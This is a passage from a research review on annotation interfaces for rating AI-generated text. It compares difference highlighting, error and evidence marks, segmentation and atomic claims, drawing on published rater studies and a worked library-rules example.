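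### Google's pilot on comparing summaries

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) is the experiment that comes closest to testing highlighting in preference comparisons. Six trained raters at Google, each with at least six months' experience of the work, judged summaries of web articles, 500 documents on their usual screen and 500 on a new one. Each document received three sets of ratings.

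When a rater clicked on a word, the new screen highlighted every instance of it in the article and the summaries. The highlights showed where the summaries overlapped with the article, which helped raters check whether a summary covered a topic or where a name came from. About 64 per cent of the words they selected were nouns.

Gooding and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Average kappa was 0.59 on the old screen and 0.46 on the new one. It was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations on the new screen, so some of the drop may have come from raters being new to it.

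The task changed along with the screen, so the pilot cannot show whether highlighting caused the drop. Raters picked the best of five summaries on the old screen, but on the new one they decided how many to select and ranked them, which was harder and took longer. The researchers attribute the drop to both changes and planned further experiments that would keep the task the same.

Raters also differed greatly in how much they used the tool. One highlighted no words, while another highlighted 509 of the group's 1,836. All six nevertheless wrote that the feature was useful, though the researchers suspect that employees may have felt some pressure to praise it. The two most active raters often highlighted different words in the same documents. In the 71 documents that both highlighted, the words they both chose made up 22 per cent of one rater's highlights and 56 per cent of the other's.

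The results for individual raters don't clearly show that highlighting lowered agreement either. The rater who never used it was the only one whose average agreement with the others rose, from 0.44 to 0.46. But the heaviest user's agreement fell by 0.10, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for the other four. If highlighting had been the main cause, the heaviest user would probably have had one of the larger drops. Six raters are too few to settle the question, and agreement doesn't measure whether they chose better summaries.

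No published experiment appears to have compared raters who see automatic difference highlighting with raters who see a plain screen when both make preference comparisons. Shi and colleagues' interface, DxHF, links similar claims across two responses, but it also rewrites the responses as lists, so a test of the whole interface cannot isolate the effect of the links. The detection formula requires detection rates for marked and unmarked errors, which have not been measured for difference highlighting alone.

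## Highlighting suspected errors and supporting evidence

Some interfaces mark text that software or a person has judged to be probably wrong, or to be useful for deciding whether a response is right. Researchers have tested these marks more thoroughly than difference highlighting. A few experiments also recorded how often people caught unmarked errors, which provides the most direct evidence available on how well people check the text an interface leaves unmarked. Participants checked answers against sources, reviewed translations, sorted documents or corrected code, but no experiment used preference comparisons.

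The marks in these experiments highlight probable errors in the response, source passages that support it, or source passages that contradict it. Suppose a rater in the library example has the library's rules open beside response A. An error mark would colour "21 days" in A. A contradiction mark would colour the 28-day rule in the source when the rater clicks on A's sentence about loans. Support marks would colour nothing for that sentence, because no rule agrees with it, but they would colour the rule on reserved books when the rater clicks on A's correct statement of that rule. Support marks therefore draw attention to correct claims, so they are the most likely of the three kinds to cause displacement.

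### Marking support with and without contradictions

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared support marks with contradiction marks. Thirty people read short answers of two to four sentences beside the source documents and decided whether to cite each sentence as it stood or leave it out. For 15 of the sentences, the sources contained only support. For the other 20, they contained both support and a contradiction, and the researchers counted leaving the sentence out as the right decision.

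Each participant used three screens, each with different answers. One showed the sources without highlights. On another, clicking a sentence in the answer highlighted the passages that supported it in green. The third also highlighted contradicting passages in red. Human annotators chose all the highlights, so the experiment tested the idea of marking evidence rather than any software's ability to find it.

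| Screen | Contradicted sentences left out | Uncontradicted sentences kept | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sources | 27.9% | 73.0% | 114.2 |
| Support in green | 23.4% | 77.6% | 90.7 |
| Support in green, contradictions in red | 51.9% | 85.8% | 116.9 |

The green-only screen is a direct test of displacement, because every contradiction on it was unmarked. Participants caught 23.4 per cent of contradictions with it and 27.9 per cent with the plain sources. This gap is only suggestive, because one this large would appear by chance in about one study in seven if green marks had no effect (p = 0.135), and the researchers had recruited only enough people to detect large effects. They suspect what they call a false-completeness bias, in which people who see a green passage assume they have seen all the relevant evidence. Adding red marks raised the detection rate by 28.5 percentage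 points over green alone, a statistically significant gain.

Accounting for false alarms changes the interpretation of the green-only result. With the plain sources, participants left out 27.9 per cent of the contradicted sentences and 27.0 per cent of the uncontradicted ones, a d′ of about 0.03, so they barely distinguished the two. With green marks, the rates were 23.4 and 22.4 per cent, and d′ was again about 0.03. Red marks raised d′ to about 1.12. The averages suggest that green marks made people slightly more willing to accept any sentence, but no worse at spotting conflicts. However, these participants caught so few conflicts with the plain sources that they had little skill to lose, and more careful raters might lose more.

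Participants kept nearly half of the contradicted sentences even when the contradiction was highlighted in red. Some may have seen the conflict and sided with the supporting passage, which was on the same screen. The red highlights also cancelled the time savings from the green ones. Chu and colleagues suggest that people spent that time weighing conflicts they would otherwise have skipped, and that the sources were too short for highlights to save much searching.

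### The detection formula with measured rates

These results supply all three rates in the detection formula. The plain screen gives d_0 = 27.9 per cent, the red marks give d_m = 51.9 per cent, and the green-only screen can stand in for d_u, at 23.4 per cent. The break-even share is then:

(27.9 − 23.4) / (51.9 − 23.4) = 0.16

A tool that marked more than about 16 per cent of the contradictions would therefore raise overall detection. Chu and colleagues also tested software that finds contradictions automatically. Their model, which reads the whole answer and all the sources together, found 18 of 24 contradictions that occurred naturally in the documents. Another model, which they trained on the same data but which compares one pair of sentences at a time, found only one.

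| Source of the marks | Share marked (m) | Predicted detection (D) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 27.9% |
| Model that compares sentence pairs | 0.04 | 24.6% |
| Model that reads everything together | 0.75 | 44.8% |
| Human annotators | 1.00 | 51.9% |

On these figures, the weaker model would leave people worse off than if there were no marks. But this prediction depends on the stand-in for d_u, which comes from a screen where participants never saw red marks. Someone who has seen red marks on other sentences may assume an unmarked sentence is correct. If that lowered d_u to 10 per cent, the break-even share would rise to 43 per cent. If the gap between 27.9 and 23.4 is due to chance, there is no displacement and any share of correct marks would help.

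The calculation also leaves out sentences marked by mistake. In the main test, about one in ten of the contradictions that the better model reported was not a real contradiction, and red marks on good sentences would probably raise false alarms. Annotators wrote 3,246 of the contradictions in the researchers' collection, and only 94 occurred naturally.

### Highlighted facts in worked answers

*HoT* introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, a technique for marking the facts in a question that support an answer. A language model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes a worked answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts, and the interface shows the tags as coloured highlights.

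Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. The answers came from a pool of 120 written by models from 2024, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw identical text with the highlight tags removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
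| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster and accepted more right answers, but they also failed to catch far more wrong ones. They seem to have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more ready to say "correct", because d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14.

The way the researchers scored overruns may exaggerate both differences. Students had two minutes per answer, and any overrun was recorded as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran over more often. Each overrun would have counted as a success on a wrong answer and a failure on a right one, the same pattern the researchers attribute to highlighting.

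The errors that students missed show how highlights can mislead. In one reading question, the model had to count a player's field goals in a football match. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered two. In one arithmetic question it left out a subtraction, and in another it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In both cases, the highlights correctly marked the figures taken from the question, but they didn't show whether the calculations were right.

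Whether highlights raise a checker's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If M is the share of right answers, the two groups score:

- with highlights: 84.5M + 54.8(1 − M)
- without highlights: 78.8M + 72.2(1 − M)

People judge answers equally accurately with and without highlights when the model is right about 75% of the time. The models in *HoT* were usually right more often than that, and *HoT* estimates that highlights raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points. But if 90 out of 100 answers were right, people with highlights would accept about five more of the right answers and miss about two more of the ten wrong ones. Highlights are therefore a poor choice for someone whose task is to find errors.

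### Links that lead to the conflicting passage

Highlighting source passages had the opposite effect in *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), which tested links between AI-written summaries and the medical notes they came from. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. The analysis covered 20 people with a median age of 60, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council.

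Each participant answered eight questions, half with links and half without. Four questions concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the notes or added to them. The researchers wrote these questions so that people had to notice the discrepancy to answer correctly. The other four concerned summaries that doctors had checked.

| Summaries | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
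| With invented content | 70% (28 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Checked by doctors | 90% (36 of 40) | 75% (30 of 40) |

Nearly all of the gain came from the summaries with invented content, and the difference on the checked summaries was not statistically significant. On the faulty summaries, people took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 minutes without. They were about equally confident with or without links, although without them they got seven out of eight questions wrong.

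The links probably helped because the software connected each phrase to the most closely related passage, even if that passage contradicted it. One summary reported extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, and the link led to a line recording that the condition was stable. The green-only screen in Chu and colleagues' study would have left that line unhighlighted. A phrase with no basis in the note could also end up with no link, so a missing highlight in these summaries was a warning.

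Part of the effect came from the questions, which directed people to the part of the summary that was wrong. A preference rater has to decide which of many phrases to check without that help. Doctors reviewed 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make an unsupported claim look supported, and that an index to the source could discourage people from reading all of it.

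### Marking probable errors in translations

Error marks are closest to what a preference rater needs, because they appear in the response itself. In the fullest test, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), 21 professional translators marked each error in English-to-German translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. With assistance, they started from errors that a GPT-4-based program had already marked, and could keep, change or delete each mark.

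With assistance, translators' time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but their time per segment, which averaged 18 words, fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per marked error fell so much because translators finished with 1.63 marked errors per segment with assistance, compared with 0.45 without it. The program alone had marked 1.51. The study had no independent count of the real errors, so it is unclear how many of the extra marks were right. Where the program had marked exactly one error, translators deleted it 28 per cent of the time.

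Zouhar and colleagues looked in three ways for automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. They first checked whether translators made fewer changes to the marks as the work went on, which would suggest growing complacency. The number of changes stayed about the same.

The researchers planted errors that the program had not marked. Every 100 segments included 12 of these checks, and each translator saw both the damaged and the original version. Because the planted errors were always unmarked, they test whether highlighting draws attention away from errors the program misses.

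| What the translator did | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged version than in the original | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the damaged version the lower score | 86% | 76% |

Translators who saw AI error marks found more of the unmarked errors than those who worked without marks, the opposite of what would happen if marks drew attention away from unmarked errors. However, their scores distinguished the damaged version from the original less reliably. One reason may be that marks on the original lowered its score, which averaged 75.8 with marks and 79.5 without, while damaged versions averaged 52.6 in both groups.

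The planted errors were also easy to spot. In the study's example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". A translator could notice that while only skimming the unmarked text. A plausible wrong date or a missing "not" would be harder to spot, and closer to the errors that preference raters have to find.

In the last check, translators accepted 84 per cent of the program's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73 per cent in the document just after. Seeing the program miss an obvious error made them more sceptical, so the planted errors may have kept them more alert than they would be in routine work.

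Translators marked no errors in 88 per cent of the segments the program had left unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the program misses little, but translators could have produced the same figure by trusting the program and overlooking errors it had missed. The researchers also propose leaving unmarked segments out of the review, which would save up to 24 per cent of the cost but leave any errors in those segments unnoticed.

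The gain in the QE4PE study also suggests that error marks help overall, though it leaves the question of displacement open.

### Marking uncertainty in computer code

A language model generates text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so software can highlight the least likely tokens. This takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but an unlikely token isn't necessarily wrong. For example, a function can have many reasonable names, so any one of them may be unlikely.

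*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of highlighting possible errors in AI-generated code. Thirty programmers corrected faulty code from Codex, an early code-writing model, under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the least probable tokens, and highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely need to change. Highlighting the least probable tokens was no better than having no highlights. Highlighting the tokens most likely to need changing made programmers faster, and they edited the highlighted code more often.

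In one example, the code contained 1 where it needed −1. The probability highlights marked the function's name, which was not an error, while the other highlights marked the place that needed the change.

The researchers made the successful highlights by asking other programmers to correct the same pieces of code. They used the share who changed each token to estimate its chance of needing an edit, though only six people worked on each piece. The experiment shows that people benefit from marks on the right tokens, but software would have to predict those tokens in code that nobody has corrected. The same difficulty applies to long responses. A model may have been very confident when it wrote "21 days", in which case probability highlights would leave the figure unmarked.

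### When highlights point at the wrong text

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varied the quality of highlights. Crowd workers decided whether research abstracts concerned older adults, whether they concerned technology for online social contact, or whether product reviews were about books. The highlights marked text that might help with the decision, so they were closest to evidence marks. The researchers graded the highlights for quality and set up groups in which 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent of documents had useful ones. The first experiment had 1,337 workers.

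Good highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text. On the question about older adults, median accuracy was 67 per cent with plain text and 78 per cent when all highlights were useful, but the groups varied too much for the difference to be reliable. Bad highlights could harm performance. On the question about social technology, the researchers measured performance using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when workers accept unsuitable documents or reject suitable ones.

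| Documents | F1 |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.72 |
| Uninformative highlights | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Misleading highlights, in the group with 66% useful | 0.55 |
| Misleading highlights, in the group with 33% useful | 0.18 |
| Misleading highlights, in the group with none useful | 0.33 |

Compared with having no highlights, scores were slightly lower when highlights missed the point and much lower when they suggested the wrong decision. This comparison is rough because the score without highlights covers all the documents, and the documents with misleading highlights may have been harder.

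Misleading highlights did the least harm in the group where most highlights were good. Simple over-reliance doesn't explain this, because people who had learned to trust the highlights should have followed the bad ones most often. On this question, the group with no useful highlights was faster than workers with plain text, with a median of 18.5 seconds versus 32.5. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere. They may also have put in less effort, since they were significantly less accurate than the group whose highlights were all useful.

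A second experiment gave workers longer tasks on the same question, with 83 per cent of highlights useful. Highlights cut the median decision time by 44 per cent when each page held more documents, and by 34 per cent when there were more pages. Median accuracy stayed at 67 per cent throughout. On the longer pages, 41 per cent of the workers assigned to highlights took the task, compared with 23 per cent of those assigned plain text, so the workers who took the plain-text task may have been unusually committed.

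The researchers also tested automatic highlights from software of that period. Between 18 and 62 per cent of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question, and none of the programs used alone matched the F1 of plain text. One program searched for the passage that best answered the question and returned something even when the document contained no answer. In an abstract unrelated to social technology, it still highlighted the nearest phrase, which made the abstract look relevant.

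### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the highlights mark. People missed more errors when highlights showed only where an answer agreed with its source, at least in *HoT* and perhaps on the green-only screen. They caught more when highlights led them to the conflicting passage or to the error itself. Even a highlight that correctly marks support for a claim doesn't help readers find a contradiction elsewhere in the source.

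It also matters how accurate the marks are and which errors they miss. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the red marks came from people who had no part in writing the answers. In *HoT*, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, so a fact it overlooked could be missing from both. Zouhar and colleagues report a related problem. Their GPT-4-based program ranked GPT-4's own translations first, and so did the translators who worked from its marks. In a preference comparison, a model that misses its own family's errors would put fewer marks on that family's response, and the rater might choose that response because it has fewer marks.

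Some tools also favour recall, so they mark as many real errors as possible but make more wrong marks. In the detection formula, this raises m and leaves fewer errors in unmarked text. Zouhar and colleagues chose such a tool because a translator can delete a wrong mark faster than they can search a whole text for a missing one. This works when people have to deal with every mark, but a preference rater usually only has to choose a response, so a wrong mark can stay on the screen and count against good text. The translators' average scores were about five points lower with AI marks than without, although they could delete any mark they disagreed with.

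A tool that marks only high-confidence errors avoids most false alarms but leaves more errors unmarked. Its few marks may also be so reliable that raters stop checking the unmarked text. Research on crowd workers and translators suggests that people adjust to the quality of the marks they see, so designers cannot find the best balance between false alarms and missed errors from the tool's accuracy alone.

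### Error and evidence marks on the library example

The table below is for an accurate tool that has the library's rules. The last two columns show which rules the tool would highlight when the rater clicks the relevant sentence.

| Fault | Error marks | Support marks | Contradiction marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differing error | 21 days in A | Nothing for A, the 28-day rule for B | The 28-day rule, for A |
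| The shared error | Unlimited renewals in both | Nothing | The two-renewal rule, for both |
| The omission | Nothing | The reserved-books rule, for A only | Nothing |
| The contradiction | The £12 fee in A | The 50p daily rate | The £10 limit |
| The guess | The 7-day DVD loan, if the tool also marks unsupported claims | Nothing | Nothing |

Error marks and contradiction marks both expose the shared error, which is their main advantage over difference highlighting.

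Support marks are most misleading on the £12 fee. A late book does cost 50p a day under the rules, so the rater sees a highlighted rule that fits A's multiplication, while the £10 limit is not highlighted. A less careful tool could make the same mistake by treating the rule that allows two renewals as support for the claim that there is no limit.

B's missing rule is hard to show with any of these marks, because B has no sentence about it to click on. Kambhamettu and colleagues' interface would help here, because it lets readers hold down a key to highlight every part of the source that the summary covers. With B on the screen, the rule on reserved books would stay unhighlighted among the highlighted rules, and a rater looking for gaps could see it.

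How a rater judges the DVD guess depends on how the tool treats claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the tool leaves them unmarked, a rater may take the lack of a red mark as approval. If it always highlights the nearest rule, as one of the 2019 programs did, the 28-day loan period might appear beside the claim about DVDs, and the rater could not tell whether that period applied to them.

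A tool needs the library's rules to do all of this. Without them, it could still mark the £12 fee, because response A contradicts itself, and detect that the two responses give different loan periods, 21 and 28 days. But it would have to guess which period was right, and marking B's correct 28 days as an error would push the rater towards A's wrong figure.

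## Splitting long outputs into segments

Raters can skip unhighlighted text when a response is shown with highlights. They are much less free to skip text when the response is split into segments, because they have to judge each one. Unlike most atomic claims, segments keep the response's original wording and order.

A rater who judges every segment has at least looked at every error contained in a single segment. The rater is most likely to miss errors that can't be found by reading one segment alone, such as two statements that conflict or a rule that is missing.

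### Ways to divide a response

Designers first choose how long each segment should be. In *LONGEVAL*, a study of how people judge summaries of 150 words or more, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found that sentences often held too much information for one judgement. For example, a reader cannot give a single verdict on "Loans last 21 days, and you cannot renew reserved books" if only the second half is right. The researchers therefore split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, but because of the cost they did not divide them into single names and numbers. Judging whole sections takes fewer judgements, but each one covers many statements.

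Designers also decide how much of the surrounding text to show. Some translation studies show raters single sentences in random order. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), raters saw sentences in their original order, each with the one before and the one after. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) compares two screens from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Raters in 2019 saw one segment at a time and could not go back, while those in 2020 saw the whole document and could change earlier scores. Krishna and colleagues highlighted one clause at a time inside the full summary.

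Raters may judge all the segments or only a sample, and someone has to turn their judgements into one score or preference.

### Clause judgements and agreement between raters

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what they say. Some raters gave each summary a single score. Others answered yes or no for each clause, and the score was the share of yes answers. Three people judged each summary or clause. The table shows how far their scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

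| Summaries | One score for the whole | Average of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The drop from 18.5 to 6.8 is the largest of the three. The two methods also used different people and different scales. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project that used a 1-to-100 scale. For the articles, raters used a 0-to-5 scale, so a one-step disagreement counts as 20 points.

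The WMT ratings support the main finding and avoid this complication, because the same people scored both segments and whole documents from 0 to 100. On both screens, Grundkiewicz and colleagues found closer agreement on the average segment score than on the document score.

Averaging lowers spread even if raters are no more careful. Suppose a response has 25 segments and a rater misjudges each one with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The error in a single yes-or-no judgement has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, or 30 points out of 100. Averaging n judgements divides this by √n:

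SD of the average = 30 / √25 = 6 points

Averaging scores across raters does not remove mistakes they all make. Suppose 5 of the 25 segments are wrong, so the true score is 80, but three of the errors are plausible enough that every rater accepts them. If the raters make no other mistakes, they all give 92, agreeing perfectly on a score that is 12 points too high. Three people who score the whole response at 70, 80 and 90 disagree widely, but their average is correct.

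Krishna and colleagues did not test whether clause-by-clause judgements or whole-summary scores were more accurate. Both methods ranked the summarising models in the same order, which suggests that they measure roughly the same thing. In a separate test, raters judged 50 clauses with planted errors and 50 without, and got 93 per cent right without highlights in the source to help them. No group gave whole-summary scores on the same material, so there is no figure to compare this with. The researchers had also edited the text around each planted error to keep the summary consistent, which removed any contradictions a rater might have found.

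Judging summaries clause by clause saved little reading. Nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. In the planted-error test, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall, but 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary, when they were still getting to know the source. At 41 seconds each, 40 clauses would take about 27 minutes.

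### Judging only some of the segments

To cut this cost, Krishna and colleagues tried using a random sample of each summary's clauses. They compared the resulting scores with the full ones using Kendall's tau, which counts how often two sets of scores put pairs of summaries in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With half the clauses, the 95 per cent interval for tau was 0.78 to 0.89. If there are no ties, that range corresponds to 89 to 94.5 per cent of pairs keeping their order. Some of this agreement arises because the full score includes the judgements used in the half score.

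The spread between raters rose by 30 to 40 per cent. This is similar to the 41 per cent expected from the square-root rule, under which halving the number of judgements multiplies the spread by √2. For the biomedical summaries, raters differed more when they judged 30 per cent of the clauses or fewer than when they gave the whole summary a single score.

Sampling works better for estimating how many errors a text has than for finding a particular one. If a response has only one error, a rater who judges a random half of the segments has a 50 per cent chance of not judging the one that contains it. With three raters, each given their own random half, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them judges it. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may miss problems in summaries with few errors, though the models they tested made many. Preference raters often compare two good responses,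 and a single error can decide which one they choose.

### Marking passages before choosing a response

Raters can also select the segments themselves. In a 2025 study of text spans, CH-Wang and colleagues asked four people to highlight passages they liked or disliked in each of two responses, tick their reasons, and then choose the better response. Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. The full task took 455 seconds per pair, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. The difference was probably small because raters had to read both responses carefully in either case.

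The marks were useful for training. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a small model to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges compared its answers with those of a model trained on ordinary choices between two responses. The small model's rating was 169 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons, although the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

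This gain doesn't show that marking passages made raters more accurate. The rewriting produced new pairs with clearer differences, which could improve training even if the raters' choices stayed the same. The responses contained no planted errors, so the study couldn't measure what share of errors raters caught. Raters could also dislike a passage for its wordiness or tone, so a disliked passage wasn't necessarily wrong.

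Raters agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the raters may not have disagreed about the passages, since they didn't have to mark every fault and might have accepted each other's marks. But when the goal is to find errors, text that one rater left unmarked is only weakly supported as sound.

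### What raters miss when they judge parts

Some of the clearest evidence that segment size affects people's judgments comes from translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators judged whether a human or a machine translation better preserved the meaning of the original. They showed no statistically significant preference when judging single sentences, but significantly preferred the human translation when judging entire documents.

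*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation of a news article that used two different names for the same cultural festival in consecutive sentences, one of them "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A rater who sees only the second sentence can't see the inconsistency, so they have little reason to object.

Showing the rest of the document may not be enough. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had ten professional translators score segments of English-to-Korean translations. Some documents came from one translation system. Others mixed segments from several systems, so that names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next. The researchers treat each score as the sum of two parts:

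segment score = score the segment would get alone + effect of the surrounding text

Across the experiment, the same segments appeared in both mixed and coherent documents, so any difference in average scores should come from the surrounding text. If raters penalised inconsistency, the mixed documents would score lower. The mixed documents averaged 86.9 out of 100 and the coherent ones 86.1, and the two averages were statistically equivalent.

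Yet people could see the inconsistency when asked about it. Three raters compared matching passages to decide which read like the work of a single translator, and they picked the coherent passage in 87.3 per cent of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring method gives raters no place to record what they notice. Raters who are scoring segments may instead not look for inconsistency, since the direct question told people what to look for.

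The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a stricter kind of isolation, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges estimated how likely each step was to be valid, and an argument passed only if every step did.

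With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, this method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. With another setting, nine false claims passed, eight of them because judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. Some quotations were also misleading out of context. For example, one reviewer called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were at high school, but other details in the review suggested they were older.

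The experiment had no judges who read the whole review, so it can't show how much the isolation hurt the judges' performance. Ought lists other weaknesses, including that some judges worked on several steps of the same argument. Still, the judges had trouble with missing evidence, as one would expect if omissions are hard to notice when reading only one segment.

Splitting by subject had different effects in a study of code review where all participants could still open the rest of the code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and students to check changes to a small computer game. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code as one change, and the other half received them as two separate changes. Both versions contained the same three planted defects.

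| | Combined (14 people) | Split (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it is based on seven comments in all. The study was too small to rule out a moderate change in the detection rate in either direction. Screen recordings showed that participants who saw the split changes looked up related code more often. Di Biase and colleagues think this explains why these participants raised fewer false alarms. It also suggests that segments need not isolate raters from context if the interface makes that context easy to reach.

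### Segmenting the library example

In the library example, how well segmentation works depends on what else the rater can see. The table compares three screens. On two, the rater judges one sentence at a time, either with nothing else shown or with the library's rules open. The third screen shows no rules but places A's and B's sections on the same topic side by side.

| Fault | Sentence alone | Sentence with the rules | Matching sections of A and B |
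|---|---|---|---|
| The differing error | 21 days looks plausible | The rules give 28 days | 21 and 28 conflict |
| The shared error | Unlimited renewals look plausible | The rules allow two | A and B agree |
| The omission | B has no sentence to judge | B has no sentence to judge | A has a rule that B lacks |
| The contradiction | 24 × 50p is £12 | Clear only if the rater checks the £10 limit | £10 and £12 are in the same section |
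| The guess | 7 days looks plausible | The rules don't mention DVDs | B has no section on DVDs |

A rater who judges each sentence in isolation misses the contradiction because the £10 limit is elsewhere in A, and misses the omission because they never receive a segment for the missing rule. Showing whole sections helps the rater catch both, provided that A keeps everything about late fees together. If the £10 limit is in an introduction and the £12 example is at the end, the contradiction is again split between two segments. To catch the shared error, the rater still needs to know the rules or be given them.

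### Combining the judgements

Scores can be misleading even when a rater finds every fault. Suppose each response has 40 sentences and each false or unsupported statement takes up one sentence. A then has four bad sentences and B has only one, because B's other fault is a missing rule, which no sentence contains. The table combines the judgements in three ways. One uses a formula from translation that subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error, with every fault here counted as major.

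| Method | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good sentences | 90% | 97.5% | B wins |
| Every sentence must pass | Fails | Fails | No preference |
| Five points off for each error | −20 | −5 | B wins |
| The same, with B's omission counted | −20 | −10 | B wins by less |

The average makes B look nearly perfect. Its one bad sentence lowers its score by 2.5 points, although a reader who believes that renewals are unlimited could run up a £10 fee. A trivial mistake would lower the score by the same amount. Padding also raises the average, since 40 more correct but useless sentences would bring B's score to 98.75 per cent. Krishna and colleagues weighted every clause equally. They acknowledge that some clauses matter more, but note that importance varies between subjects and readers.

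Requiring every sentence to pass prevents good sentences from hiding a bad one, but it also makes long responses very likely to fail. Here A and B both fail because of the error they share, so neither is preferred. Subtracting points for each error also keeps bad sentences from being hidden, but long responses lose more points because they have more room for mistakes. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that scores −10 for two major errors. Repeating the text lowers the score to −20, although its quality has not changed.

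They also give raters a tag for omissions, which a rater could use to record B's missing rule, but only after noticing that it was missing.

### A final look at the whole response

Defenders of segmentation can reply that after judging the segments, a rater can still reread both responses, look for conflicts and gaps, and give an overall preference that isn't calculated by a formula.

Kocmi and colleagues provide some support for letting raters make the final judgement. Their raters marked major and minor errors in each segment of a translation, then scored the segment from 0 to 100. Rankings of translation systems based on these scores were closer to those from an independent set of expert annotations than rankings based on applying the penalty formula to the same error marks. Each score covered only one segment, so the result doesn't show whether raters would find faults that span several.

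Asking for an overall score may also make raters mark errors less thoroughly. In the same study, raters who gave an overall score marked 56 per cent of planted errors, while a group that had to classify every error and gave no overall score marked 76 per cent. The second group's experience with its method may explain the difference, but Kocmi and colleagues note that raters who give an overall score can lower it for an error without marking that error.

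In the WMT ratings, people scored each segment of a document and then the document as a whole. They spent an average of 12 seconds on the document score in 2019 and 6 seconds in 2020, too little to reread a long text. The document scores correlated at 0.91 and 0.92 with the average segment score, but only at 0.72 and 0.74 with the lowest. Raters therefore seem to have roughly averaged their segment scores, so a serious error among many good sentences would have little effect on the document score. In 2020, when raters could go back and change segment scores, they revised 1.9 per cent of them.

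Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the close match with the average might justify dropping the document score. That would save time but remove the only place to record a fault between segments. The match may also mean that few documents had such faults. The two years also used different texts and translation systems.

A final pass might work better if it included specific questions. Raters in Kim and colleagues' study detected inconsistency when asked about it directly. For the library example, the interface could ask whether any two statements in A conflict and what each response leaves out. But answering properly means rereading both responses, which restores much of the reading burden that segments were supposed to reduce. None of these experiments planted contradictions and omissions and then compared raters who made a final pass with raters who did not, so whether a final pass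 helps raters detect errors remains untested.

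## Breaking answers into atomic claims

A language model usually rewrites the response into atomic claims, whereas segments keep the original wording. Rewriting lets a rater judge each piece of information without first separating it from the sentence around it. But if the model changes the meaning, the rater judges a statement that isn't in the response.

### Where atomic claims come from

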